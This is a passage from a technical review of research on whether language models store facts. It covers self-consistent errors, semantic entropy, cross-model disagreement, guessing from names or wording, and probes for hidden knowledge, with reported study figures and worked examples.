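Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors and usually the worst at detecting self-consistent ones. But most of this contrast follows from how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. An error counts as self-consistent only if its answers don't vary, so a score that measures variation can hardly detect it. If every self-consistent error has zero entropy and 20% of the correct answers have some spread, the AUROC is 0.40, because the errors tie with 80% of the correct answers and look more certain than the rest. Selection also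 partly explains the high scores on inconsistent errors.

The low AUROC therefore follows almost directly from the definition. The counts of self-consistent errors are more informative, because the definition did not require them to stay level as models grew. The results for the other methods are also informative, since a classifier that reads the model's internal state does much better than chance on these errors. This means the internal state contains some sign of the error that the answers do not show.

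*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found a similar failure after instruction tuning, which trains a model that merely continues text to follow instructions. The test used ten samples per question at temperature 0.7 and examined errors that models made with high confidence. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models, which lack this training, but only 0.51 on instruction-tuned ones. The study also found that instruction tuning raised the models' confidence in thousands of wrong answers to 95% or more.

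An AUROC of 0.51 is not typical of instruction-tuned models. Farquhar and colleagues averaged 0.790, mostly with chat models, although they designed their method for arbitrary rather than systematic errors. The focus on confident errors probably explains part of the difference, as it does in Tan and colleagues' test. The nucleus cut-off of 0.9 may also contribute.

### Confident errors about facts the model can recall

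A model may repeat a wrong answer even when it has stored the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for questions that a model answers correctly under one prompt and confidently but wrongly under another. *HACK*, a later study by several of the same researchers, extended this work to more prompts.

To test whether a model knew a fact, both studies gave it three worked examples, then collected one greedy answer and five samples at temperature 0.5. They counted the fact as known if all six answers exactly matched the reference. In *HACK*, three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters met this standard for about two-thirds of TriviaQA questions and one-third of Natural Questions. The researchers then asked the same questions with different introductions. Some were instructions to be accurate, some were written in the voice of a hesitant user, and one described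 two students who only needed to pass a test. With these introductions, the models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 14% of the questions they had answered correctly all six times.

The researchers then scored the certainty of each wrong answer in three ways, by the probability of its first token, by the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and by semantic entropy. For each score, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each. Between 9% and 43% of the errors fell on the certain side of the cut-off, depending on the model, the dataset and the score. With semantic entropy, the share for Mistral 7B was 11% on TriviaQA and 20% on Natural Questions, and for its instruction-tuned version 23% and 31%.

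These percentages are shares of the errors about known facts, not of all answers. With prompts written to resemble ordinary requests, models got roughly 4% to 11% of the known facts wrong, so confident errors would affect at most about 5% of those facts. These errors are uncommon, but a system that warns only when sampled answers disagree would miss them.

It is less clear that the models held these facts as unique answers. Five matching samples rule out only rivals with a combined probability above 45%, and the low temperature weakens the evidence further. Some of the "known" facts may have had a wrong rival that became the most likely answer when the prompt changed. As a check, the researchers added a vector to the model's internal state that shifted it towards the pattern seen with correct answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors about known facts, but only 5% to 7% of the errors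 on questions the model had never answered correctly. The difference is evidence that the right answer was present in the model, but it does not rule out a rival.

Confident errors also recurred across prompts more than other errors did. On Natural Questions, with certainty measured by semantic entropy, the sets of confident errors under two different prompts overlapped by 13% to 27%, compared with 4% to 10% for randomly chosen errors about known facts. Someone who sampled only one of the misleading prompts would see the samples consistently agree on a wrong answer. Sampling the plain prompt as well would reveal the conflict, which is another reason to sample several wordings.

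### Consistent when right, inconsistent when wrong

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024), in *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, propose that a model used as a store of facts should be consistent when it is right and inconsistent when it is wrong, so that users can treat disagreement among its answers as a warning. Dong and colleagues' rule serves a different purpose because it tests only whether the answers agree, and therefore counts a repeated mistake as honest.

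Zheng and colleagues tested 26 models on two sets of 3,000 questions. The "seen" questions came from datasets based on Wikipedia, so the answers were probably in the models' training data. The "unseen" questions had no answer that a model could have learned. Some were about future events, such as who would lead a country in 2040, and others were about the birthplaces or weddings of invented people. The right response to these was to express uncertainty.

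They measured consistency with multiple-choice questions rather than repeated sampling. After a model answered a question, they gave it 20 versions of that question, each with its original answer, three similar wrong answers and an "unsure" option. The score was the percentage of versions in which the model chose its original answer again, so picking at random would give 20%. The results are for five of the models, with four worked examples in the prompt.

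| Model | Right answers, seen facts | Wrong answers, seen facts | Answers to unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 67% | 42% | 35% |
| Llama 2 70B | 85% | 62% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 86% | 57% | 36% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92% | 75% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85% | 57% | 20% |

Every model in the table was more consistent when it was right, but none came close to the ideal. Llama 3 70B repeated its wrong answers about seen facts three times out of four. Across all 26 models, consistency in right answers correlated with consistency in wrong ones (0.78), and both rose with model size.

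Wrong answers about seen facts were much more stable than answers to unseen questions. This may be because many errors about real subjects come from something in the training data, such as a misconception or a related fact, while the data contains nothing specific about an invented person for the model to repeat. The Llama models' answers to unseen questions were still more stable than random choice, possibly because of guessing habits. The multiple-choice format may raise all the scores, because it shows the model its first answer again.

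A more consistent model may not be safer. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compared how consistently models applied medical concepts across related prompts with how often they committed known medical mistakes. Among models with similar scores on medical tests, the more consistent ones were more prone to the mistakes. But within one model, consistency on a concept did not predict whether the model was prone to mistakes involving it. The result may help someone choose between models, but it doesn't help them decide whether to trust a particular answer.

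### Evidence from newer models

Tan, Simhi, Zheng and their colleagues tested models released in 2024 or earlier, and most of the open models had fewer than 30 billion parameters. Evidence from newer models comes mainly from mathematics and difficult multiple-choice questions, which test reasoning more than memory.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) examines what happens when a model reasons before it answers. Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights, so comparing the two modes isolates the effect of reasoning. Althoubi drew eight answers per question from the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If six answers are wrong, with four giving one answer and two giving another, this chance is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5), or about 0.47.

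Reasoning made wrong answers more likely to agree in all ten comparisons. For the larger model, the chance of agreement rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on a set of mathematics problems and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning, so the increase could have arisen because the remaining errors were on different, harder questions. But the effect persisted on questions that the model repeatedly got wrong both with and without reasoning, in all nine comparisons that had enough such questions.

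Althoubi also reports an audit by Ding (2026) in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. The figure is approximate because the data came from students on a graduate course, who did not record the exact version of the model they ran. Some of the agreement came from the position of the answer options. When Ding shuffled them, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 0.50 to 0.29. Open questions avoid that problem and are usually easier than GPQA, so 48% is probably much too high for ordinary facts.

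Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to study why a model's sampled answers agree on a wrong answer. For each question, they used some runs to estimate how often the model gave each answer. They then simulated independent draws with those probabilities and compared the agreement among the draws with the agreement in another run whose majority answer was wrong. For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition with open answers. For five open models from the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 families, with 9 to 122 billion parameters, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement.

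A repeated wrong answer therefore usually reflects a consistently high probability that the model gives to that answer, so a second batch of samples will usually repeat the error. These experiments do not show how often the strongest models of 2026 repeat wrong answers to closed-book factual questions. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that increasing model size alone will not eliminate such errors, but their trend comes from models with at most 72 billion parameters, and applying it to much larger and differently trained models is speculative.

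### Asking a second model

Another model's answers might expose errors that a model's own samples can't. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. *HACK* likewise found that models differed in which known facts they got wrong. The overlap between any two models was 0.09 to 0.16, on a scale where 1 means identical sets.

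Tan and colleagues used this difference to improve error detection. They passed the first model's answer to a second model, trained a classifier on each model's internal state, and combined the two scores. For self-consistent errors, with classifiers trained on the other dataset, this raised the AUROC from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88. The second model needs to process the answer only once, but researchers need access to its internal state.

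*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* describes a method that needs only the text of the answers. It measures how similar a model's samples are to each other and subtracts their average similarity to the samples of other models. If one model's samples are all 1932 and the other models' samples are all 1931, and different years count as having no similarity, the difference is 1 − 0 = 1, the largest possible. If every model's samples are all 1932, the difference is zero. The method adds this difference to the usual measure of spread among the model's own samples.

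The study compared ten samples from one model with two from each of five models, so both approaches used ten answers. The combined score was better on average on every dataset, with the largest gain, 0.15 AUROC, on HotpotQA. Among the 5% of answers with the least spread, where spread is least useful, wrong answers differed much more from other models' answers than right ones did.

Most of these results come from models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, but the study also tested two larger commercial models on SimpleQA. The AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are now old, and a score of 0.58 is too low to be much use for judging a single answer.

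### When models share their errors

Cross-model checks work only if models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined more than 300 models on multiple-choice questions and found that they often chose the same wrong option. According to Zhang and colleagues, this happened in 60% of the cases where two models in the study were both wrong. On one of the study's sets of questions, random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Two related Llama models chose the same wrong option 97% of the time when both were wrong. Agreement on wrong answers was higher between models with the same developer or architecture, and between more accurate models.

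*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a much higher rate when it tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. On average, 87% of the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

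These figures can be consistent with the 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found because the denominators differ. The 60% and 87% cover only cases where all the compared models were wrong, whereas the 9.6% also covers questions that the second model answered correctly or inconsistently. If the second model were wrong on 20% of the questions where the first made self-consistent errors, and gave the same wrong answer on half of those, the overlap would be 10%. Multiple-choice questions also offer only a few wrong answers, often including one written to be tempting, while an open question about a date or a name allows many.

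*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer. It draws five answers from each model, compares all 25 pairs, and divides the number of pairs that share a wrong answer by the number with at least one wrong answer. Suppose one model gives a particular wrong answer four times and the right answer once, while the other gives that wrong answer three times and the right answer twice. Both are wrong in 12 pairs, and at least one is wrong in 23, so the measure is 12/23, or about 0.52. The study finds that models whose outputs suggest they were produced in similar ways are more likely to fail together.

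Models are most likely to share errors that come from text all developers use. If much of the web repeats a myth, models trained on that text may all learn it. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* warns that its method can underestimate uncertainty when the models have similar training data. The method's gains were small on TruthfulQA, a dataset of common misconceptions. The paper attributes this to the many acceptable ways of answering those questions, but shared misconceptions would have the same effect. An error is less likely to recur in another developer's model if it comes from one model confusing two obscure people, or from one prompt.

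A second model is most useful for open questions about specific names, dates and places, and it should come from a different developer. If the two models' answers differ and the question has only one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. If the answers match, they are more likely to be true, but a match may add little evidence when the answer is a popular belief. Someone who needs to know the year a bridge opened should look it up in a reliable source.

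## Does a repeated answer come from a stored fact or from a habit of guessing?

Suppose we ask a model for the native language of someone named Emily Carter, and all 100 samples are "English". The question passes the uniqueness test, and the answer is probably right. But the model's training data may have contained nothing about this Emily Carter, and the model may answer "English" for anyone with an English-sounding name. If 940 out of 1,000 people with such names grew up speaking English, a model that does this will score 94%, with a semantic entropy of zero on every question. It will have stored an association between names and languages without storing a fact about any of the thousand people.

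Only the other 60 people help distinguish stored facts from guesses. A model that had stored their languages would answer "Welsh" or "Hindi" for them, whereas a model that guesses from names would still answer "English". Both models give the same answers for the 940, so more sampling on those people cannot distinguish the models.

### Guesses from names and from the wording of the question

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, looked for repeated guesses in GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. They invented names of people, so that the models could not have memorised facts about them, and had the models complete differently worded sentences about each person. They counted a completion as confident if it was among the three most probable under at least five wordings. GPT-2 XL confidently completed sentences about Serok Nuvrome's citizenship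 with Ukraine and Balo Windhair's with Canada. It apparently guessed Ukraine from the name. The Canada guess came from the wording, since the model also favoured Canada when "He" or "She" replaced the name.

Being among the top three is a looser standard than agreement among samples, but these examples suggest that paraphrasing the question, which helps to find rival answers, is a poor way to find guesses, because a model that guesses from a name can give the same answer to any paraphrase that keeps the name.

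Saynova and colleagues then examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that earlier studies had treated as known. For 510 of them, the model could have guessed the answer from the wording (335 facts), the name (155) or either (20). To test for guessing from a name, they gave the model a prompt such as "Astrid Lindgren is a common name in the following country:" and checked whether the answer was among its ten most probable continuations. A match shows only that the model could have guessed. Lindgren's name suggests Sweden, but the model may also have read where she was born. The checks also miss some guesses, such as when the model associates the invented name Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy.

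Some evidence suggests that recall and guessing work differently inside the network. Saynova and colleagues disrupted a model's representation of the subject, then restored one part at a time to see which parts brought the answer back. The middle layers at the last token of the subject's name mattered most for facts the model had probably memorised, while no single position stood out for guesses about invented subjects. A small classifier used such measurements to sort completions into recall, guesses from cues, random guesses and ordinary text, with 72% to 78% accuracy compared with 25% by chance.

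### How far common answers can go

Some guesses do not even need a name. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024), in *Keep Guessing?*, measured how often the right answer appears at least once in a given number of attempts. They compared sampling from a model with a baseline that ignores the question and lists the most frequent answers in the dataset's training questions. (These are example questions with answers, not the text on which the model was trained.)

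On 128 mathematics problems, Llama 3 70B found the right answer to 97% with 1,000 samples, but trying a list of common answers found it for 73%. Ten samples followed by 990 common answers reached 91%. All eight Pythia models did worse than the list. When the researchers read ten solutions with right final answers from the largest Pythia model, the reasoning was wrong in nine.

The test of factual knowledge used 128 questions from the EntityQuestions dataset and a list of the most common answers to each type of question. With enough attempts, guessing from the list overtook all four models tested, two from the Gemini family and two from Gemma 2. Against Gemini Flash, guessing did better on questions about the position a player plays, for which the training questions contain only 52 different answers, but worse on questions about the name of a person's child, for which they contain 9,608.

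The comparison somewhat favours the list, which never repeats a guess, whereas 1,000 samples contain many repeats. It also measures whether the right answer ever appears, not whether the answers agree, so it is most relevant to rules such as SliCK, which check for even one right answer among many. For a test of agreement, the corresponding baseline is to always give the most common answer. If 30% of the players in a dataset are midfielders, a model that always answers "midfielder" shows full agreement on every question and is right on 30% of them.

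### Does naming the subject change the answer?

If a model would answer "midfielder" for anyone, naming the player should make little difference to the probability of that answer. Dong, Xu and colleagues, in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, presented a test based on this idea at the 2023 NeurIPS conference. They describe a fact as a subject s, a relation r and an answer o, such as Shakespeare, occupation and playwright. Their score, KaRR (Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio), combines two comparisons:

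KaRR = √[ P(o | s, r) / P(o | r) × P(o | s, r) / P(o | s) ]

The first ratio compares the probability of "playwright" when the prompt asks for Shakespeare's occupation with its average probability when prompts ask for other people's occupations. The second compares it with the average when prompts ask other things about Shakespeare, such as who he married. Each probability covers several names and phrasings, so "dramatist" counts as "playwright" and "Swan of Avon" as Shakespeare. A fact counts as known if its score exceeds 22, a threshold chosen to match the share of facts that human raters judged GPT-2 XL to know.

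Here are four cases with invented probabilities.

| Answer | This person, this relation | Other people, this relation | This person, other relations | KaRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "English" for Emily Carter, guessed | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 12 |
| "French" for Jean Marais, guessed from the name | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 42 |
| A small town as birthplace, stored | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 300 |
| A small town as birthplace, with strong rivals | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 95 |

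KaRR rejects the guess about Carter because "English" is already likely for other people. It would also reject the answer if the model had stored it, since the probabilities could be the same. The guess about the actor Jean Marais passes because the model uses his name, so naming him changes the probability even if the model has stored nothing else about him. Dong and colleagues mention this problem in earlier methods, but their score only partly solves it. The last case also passes, although the model gives other answers 70% of the time. KaRR therefore tests for one kind of guessing, and a test of uniqueness still needs the majority share.

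Dong and colleagues applied KaRR to 20 models and 10,691 facts covering 600 relations. The share of facts counted as known ranged from 3% for T5-large to 23% for the 175-billion-parameter OPT. For GPT-2 XL, KaRR scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 with human ratings of the model's knowledge, compared with 0.32 for the answer's average probability over the same kinds of prompt.

They also tested the methods on false facts. For 14 relations, they replaced the true answer with a wrong one that GPT-2 XL tends to give when the prompt names no subject. One method, which checks whether the answer is among the model's top ten, accepted 64% of these false facts, while KaRR accepted 2%. Each accepted about 17% of the true facts. This is good evidence that KaRR rarely accepts guesses based on common answers, but the experiment did not include guesses based on names.

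### How later training narrows the answers

If a model's probabilities reflect how often it is right, a guess based on a person's name should leave some trace in the samples. A model that has learned only that 94% of people with such names speak English would answer "English" about 94% of the time and give other languages the rest of the time. It would usually fail a test that requires 95% of the answers to agree.

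In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested base models, which have learned only to predict text. The models came from four families, had 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and were tested on four datasets. When a base model answered in a word or a sentence, the share of samples that gave its most common answer roughly matched its accuracy, so answers with a 70% share were right about 70% of the time. The researchers suggest this happens because a mismatch makes a model worse at predicting text. If answers with a 70% share were right only 60% of the time, lowering their probability would improve the model's predictions, and training tends to make such improvements when they are easy to learn.

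This match broke down after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and when the model reasoned before answering. One reason may be that rewarding correct answers encourages a model to repeat its best guess. If a right answer earns one point, a model that always answers "English" earns 0.94 points on average, while one that answers "English" 94% of the time, whoever the person is, earns about 0.88. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) likewise reports that instruction tuning raised confidence without a matching gain in accuracy for three model families on reasoning questions.

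Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured the narrowing on TruthfulQA with ten samples per question. The ten answers formed a single cluster for 1.0% of questions with the base version of Qwen3-14B and for 28.5% with the assistant-trained version. In a separate comparison of training stages, the share was zero for the base model, 1.5% after training on example answers and 4.0% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two responses. Another model trained with DPO reached only 0.5%, so the effect depends heavily on the training recipe.

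These percentages also depend on how answers are clustered. Liu grouped answers by shared word pairs, which can put paraphrases in different clusters. In the main test, clustering by embeddings instead raised the share of questions whose answers formed a single cluster from 40% to 79%. Some of the difference between base and tuned models may therefore come from more uniform wording rather than more uniform meaning.

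One response is to train models to vary their answers. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) noticed that about 12% of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers on SQuAD had identical text in all ten runs. They fine-tuned models on several wordings of each correct answer, or used DPO to favour varied sets of answers over repetitive ones. Both methods train for variety in wording, but the meanings also became more varied, especially when the model was wrong.

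With the cut-off set so that 80% of correct answers passed, the share of NQ-Open errors that went unnoticed fell from 33.7% to 19.0%. The fall on SQuAD was smaller, from 30.3% to 22.4%. For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.778 to 0.807 with varied examples and to 0.816 with DPO. The varied examples lowered the model's accuracy from 69% to 61%, while DPO left it unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it more, to 56%, so variety probably didn't cause the loss.

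This kind of fine-tuning is more useful to a developer who wants warnings of errors than to an experimenter who wants to know what the original model had stored, because it changes the distribution under study, and a new rival answer may come from the training. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a related way to train a model so that the spread of meanings in its answers better matches its accuracy. If the base version of a model is available, it is simpler to sample that as well, though the base model may not have stored exactly the same facts.

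### Showing a model its own answer

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, used a different check on how firmly a model holds an answer. They asked the model a question without supporting text and had it write a background passage along with its answer. They then asked the question again with that passage as evidence. A model with a firm memory should repeat its answer.

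On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, the models changed 2.3% to 16.6% of their answers, with GPT-4 at 3.9%. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts, they changed 0.7% to 7.3%. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models may have had competing, equally plausible answers, and removed the questions whose answers changed from their later experiments.

An unchanged answer is weak evidence of memory because the passage supplies the answer, though a changed answer is a useful warning. When asked who produced the film *The Cardinal*, ChatGPT named Martin Ransohoff instead of Otto Preminger and wrote a fluent passage about Ransohoff's career. A model can support a guess in this way and then repeat it from its own text. Xie and colleagues also found that models readily accepted a coherent passage that contradicted their memory when it was the only evidence.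 A model that tends to accept whatever a passage states will usually accept a passage it wrote itself.

How the prompt presents the passage may also matter. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares a model's confidence in an answer shown as its own reply with its confidence in the same answer shown in the user's message. A model that favors its own replies could keep an answer whether or not it had stored the fact. Putting the passage in the user's message, as evidence from an unnamed source, is safer.

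### Comparing agreement with the training data

The most direct check is to look at what a model was trained on. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, did this with the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. They searched the data for the names of people, places and academic concepts, then wrote four-option multiple-choice questions about some that were very common and some that appeared exactly once. They also used questions about events after the models' release, which could not be in the training data. They took 11 answers to each question, one by greedy decoding and ten sampled at temperature 1. The results below are for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, without worked examples in the prompt.

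| Questions | Accuracy | Average majority share |
|---|---|---|
| Common subjects | 92% | 97% |
| Subjects that appear once | 68% | 82% |
| News quiz after release, filtered | 44% | 79% |
| News quiz after release, unfiltered | 42% | 65% |
| Other recent events, filtered | 44% | 80% |
| Other recent events, unfiltered | 61% | 85% |

Agreement was highest for common subjects, as we would expect if it partly reflects stored facts. But it was also high for events the model could not have read about. Picking options at random would give an average majority share of about 41% with 11 answers, well below every figure in the table. The model may have repeated its answers about these events because it ruled out implausible options, relied on older knowledge or preferred certain option letters. On the unfiltered questions about recent events, its answers agreed slightly more than they did for subjects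 that appeared once in its training data. A majority share of 80% or 85% is therefore weak evidence of whether this model has seen a fact.

The filtered sets leave out every question that any of the three OLMo 2 models answered correctly in an open format. This removes questions the models could answer from older knowledge, but it also selects for questions they get wrong. The unfiltered sets avoid that bias but keep some questions the models could answer from older knowledge. Ye and colleagues searched for exact names, so a subject they counted as appearing once may appear elsewhere under another name. The multiple-choice format probably raises agreement.

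### Controls against guessing

The simplest control is to choose relations whose answers are hard to guess. Suppose a model has stored half the facts in a test and always answers those correctly, but repeats one guess per question for the rest. If the guess is right 94% of the time, as with native languages, a unanimous correct answer raises the probability that the fact is stored from 50% to only 52%. If the guess is right 30% of the time, as with the midfielders, the probability rises to 77%. A guess at someone's birth town might be right 1% of the time, which would raise the probability to 99%. Exact dates, small towns and the names of relatives therefore make better tests than languages, countries and occupations.

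To see what the model would output without the fact, an experimenter can keep the wording of the prompt and replace Emily Carter's name with 20 similar, invented names. If the model outputs "English" for all 20 in nearly every sample, Carter's 100 matching answers are no evidence of a stored fact. Replacing the name with "this person" tests for guesses from the wording alone. The experimenter should check that the invented names do not belong to real people, as Saynova and colleagues did using Wikidata.

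Testing with invented people can also make a model look less prone to guessing than it is, because some models output refusals instead of guesses when a person is unfamiliar. Obscure real people with similar names are a useful second comparison, though the model may have stored facts about a few of them.

A baseline of common answers shows how much of a model's accuracy guessing could explain. The baseline should come from a separate set of questions about the same relation, and if the questions are about people, it should also account for the kind of name. In the example at the start of this section, always answering "English" would score 94%, so a model that scores 95% is only one point above the baseline.

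The experimenter can then look at the 60 people for whom the baseline is wrong. If the model gives the right language for 45 of them in nearly every sample, it has probably stored most of those 45 facts. This does not mean that it has stored the fact for 75% of the other 940 people, because a biography is more likely to mention someone's native language when it is unexpected.

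## If the right answer rarely or never appears, is the fact missing?

Suppose a bridge opened in 1931, and in 100 samples a model gives 1932, 1934 and a dozen other years but never 1931. The samples show only that the model probably gives 1931 less than 3% of the time in reply to that prompt. This could be because it never learned the date, or because the question fails to bring out a date it did learn. Under several of the rules in the fifth section, the fact would count as absent or unknown in either case.

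Some facts that never appear in the samples seem to be stored. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) drew 128 samples per test question from each of three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for right answers to questions about other facts. Among test questions that a model had got wrong before training and whose right answer was missing from all 128 samples, the trained model answered 6% to 13% correctly. The training should not have taught the models these facts, although it may have made them better at guessing. On SimpleQA, whose questions the models could rarely answer, accuracy hardly changed.

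Training can also make facts harder to produce. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model for a specialist subject lowered its exact-match score on TriviaQA from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed level or rose slightly. The multiple-choice tests cover different facts, so this comparison alone does not show that the model still stored the TriviaQA answers.

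### Knowledge as the ability to rank answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge in a way that does not require the model to produce the answer. They collect plausible answers to a question and pair every right answer with every wrong one. A scoring method gives each answer a number, and the model's knowledge of the fact is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher score:

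K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

If K is 1, every right answer scores above every wrong one, which they call perfect knowledge. K depends on the scoring method. External scores use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, such as the probability of the whole answer or the P(True) score described in the second section. Internal scores can also use the model's hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks clearly more pairs correctly than any external score.

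In their example, Gemma 2 9B has to name the company that produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Internal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
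| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight right-wrong pairs. By probability, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8. Scoring by P(True) raises K to 5/8, with a tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" that does not count as a success. The internal score ranks the right answer higher in all eight pairs, although "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 samples.

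The internal score is a classifier's estimate of the chance that an answer is correct, and even the highest-scoring answer gets only 0.465. So "perfect knowledge" here means that the right answers rank above the wrong ones, though each right answer can still score below 50%.

### A thousand samples per question

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, because these facts are hard to guess and have a single answer. For each question they took one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1, and a larger language model marked each answer right or wrong. If the reference answer was not among the samples, they added it by hand.

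The internal score gave a higher K than every external score for all three models and all four types of fact. The average relative difference was 40%, for example 0.70 instead of 0.50. It was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, mainly because Llama's P(True) already ranked answers well. When asked directly whether an answer was right, Llama could therefore recognise many right answers that it was unlikely to produce.

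For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. The right answer to such a question probably has a probability below 0.3%, by the bound in the fourth section. Yet in 9% of all questions, the internal score ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer, although the model had never produced it. When Gekhman and colleagues also required that no other correct wording had appeared and that the reference answer had a probability below 0.01, the share was 7.2%, or about one in eight of the questions with no right sample. If these cases are real knowledge, a fact is not necessarily missing even when all 1,000 samples are wrong.

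A right answer somewhere in 1,000 samples is also weak evidence that the fact is stored. At least one sample was right for 44% of the questions, but choosing the sample with the highest internal score gave a right answer for only 24%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of the other right answers may have been guesses.

### Does the classifier find knowledge or add it?

The internal score comes from a probe trained on labelled answers, so the probe might learn facts from its training questions, or a pattern that helps it pick right answers without using the model's memory.

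Gekhman and colleagues took several precautions against this. They removed training questions that also appeared in the test set, and for marriage questions they made sure that no person in a training question was the answer to a test question. The probe was linear, so it could only add up weighted features of the hidden state. They trained it on 2,000 questions, and 1,000 worked nearly as well.

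They also trained it only on questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing the right greedy answer to each question with one wrong answer sampled at temperature 2. If the right and wrong answers had come from different questions, the probe might have learned to tell easy questions from hard ones, which would not help it rank answers to the same question. The pairs also make it unlikely that a preference for probable answers explains the probe's results. The right answer in each pair was the one to which the model assigned the highest probability, so a probe that had learned only this preference would rank an answer the model never gives near the bottom.

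Another explanation, which is harder to exclude, is that the probe learned to score tidy names higher. The right answers in its training pairs all matched Wikidata's wording exactly, while the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling and may have been less tidy. The reference answers added by hand also used Wikidata's wording, which could have raised their scores, although many of the wrong answers they were compared with were probably tidy names too. Adding the Wikidata name of a wrong author or company to the answers for each question would test this.

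*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) gives further reason for caution. It tested a small Qwen3 model on whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96, while the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" reached 0.89 without a probe. The scores ranked the conclusions fairly well, but the threshold for "yes" was too low, and correcting only that threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the version with 8 billion parameters, the probe added only 0.008 to the AUROC.

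Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in the output probabilities. Their main explanation, a badly placed threshold, does not account for the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the answers and the threshold does not change that order. Their tasks were also artificial logic and navigation problems, which do not test stored facts. Their more relevant finding, about plausibility, is that a probe given the conclusions without the premises still scored 0.82. A similar control for factual questions would show how often a probe can pick the right author when the input does not identify the book.

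*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) compared probes trained on a model's own hidden states with probes trained on another model's. Each probe read only the question and predicted whether the first model would answer it correctly. Across all questions, the model's own states had no clear advantage, because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. On questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the model's own states did about 5% better for facts but no better for mathematics. So some of what a probe detects is specific to the model's memory, but much of it could reflect how hard the question is. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) likewise finds that hidden states can predict errors well on their own but still add little to a good combination of output-based signals.

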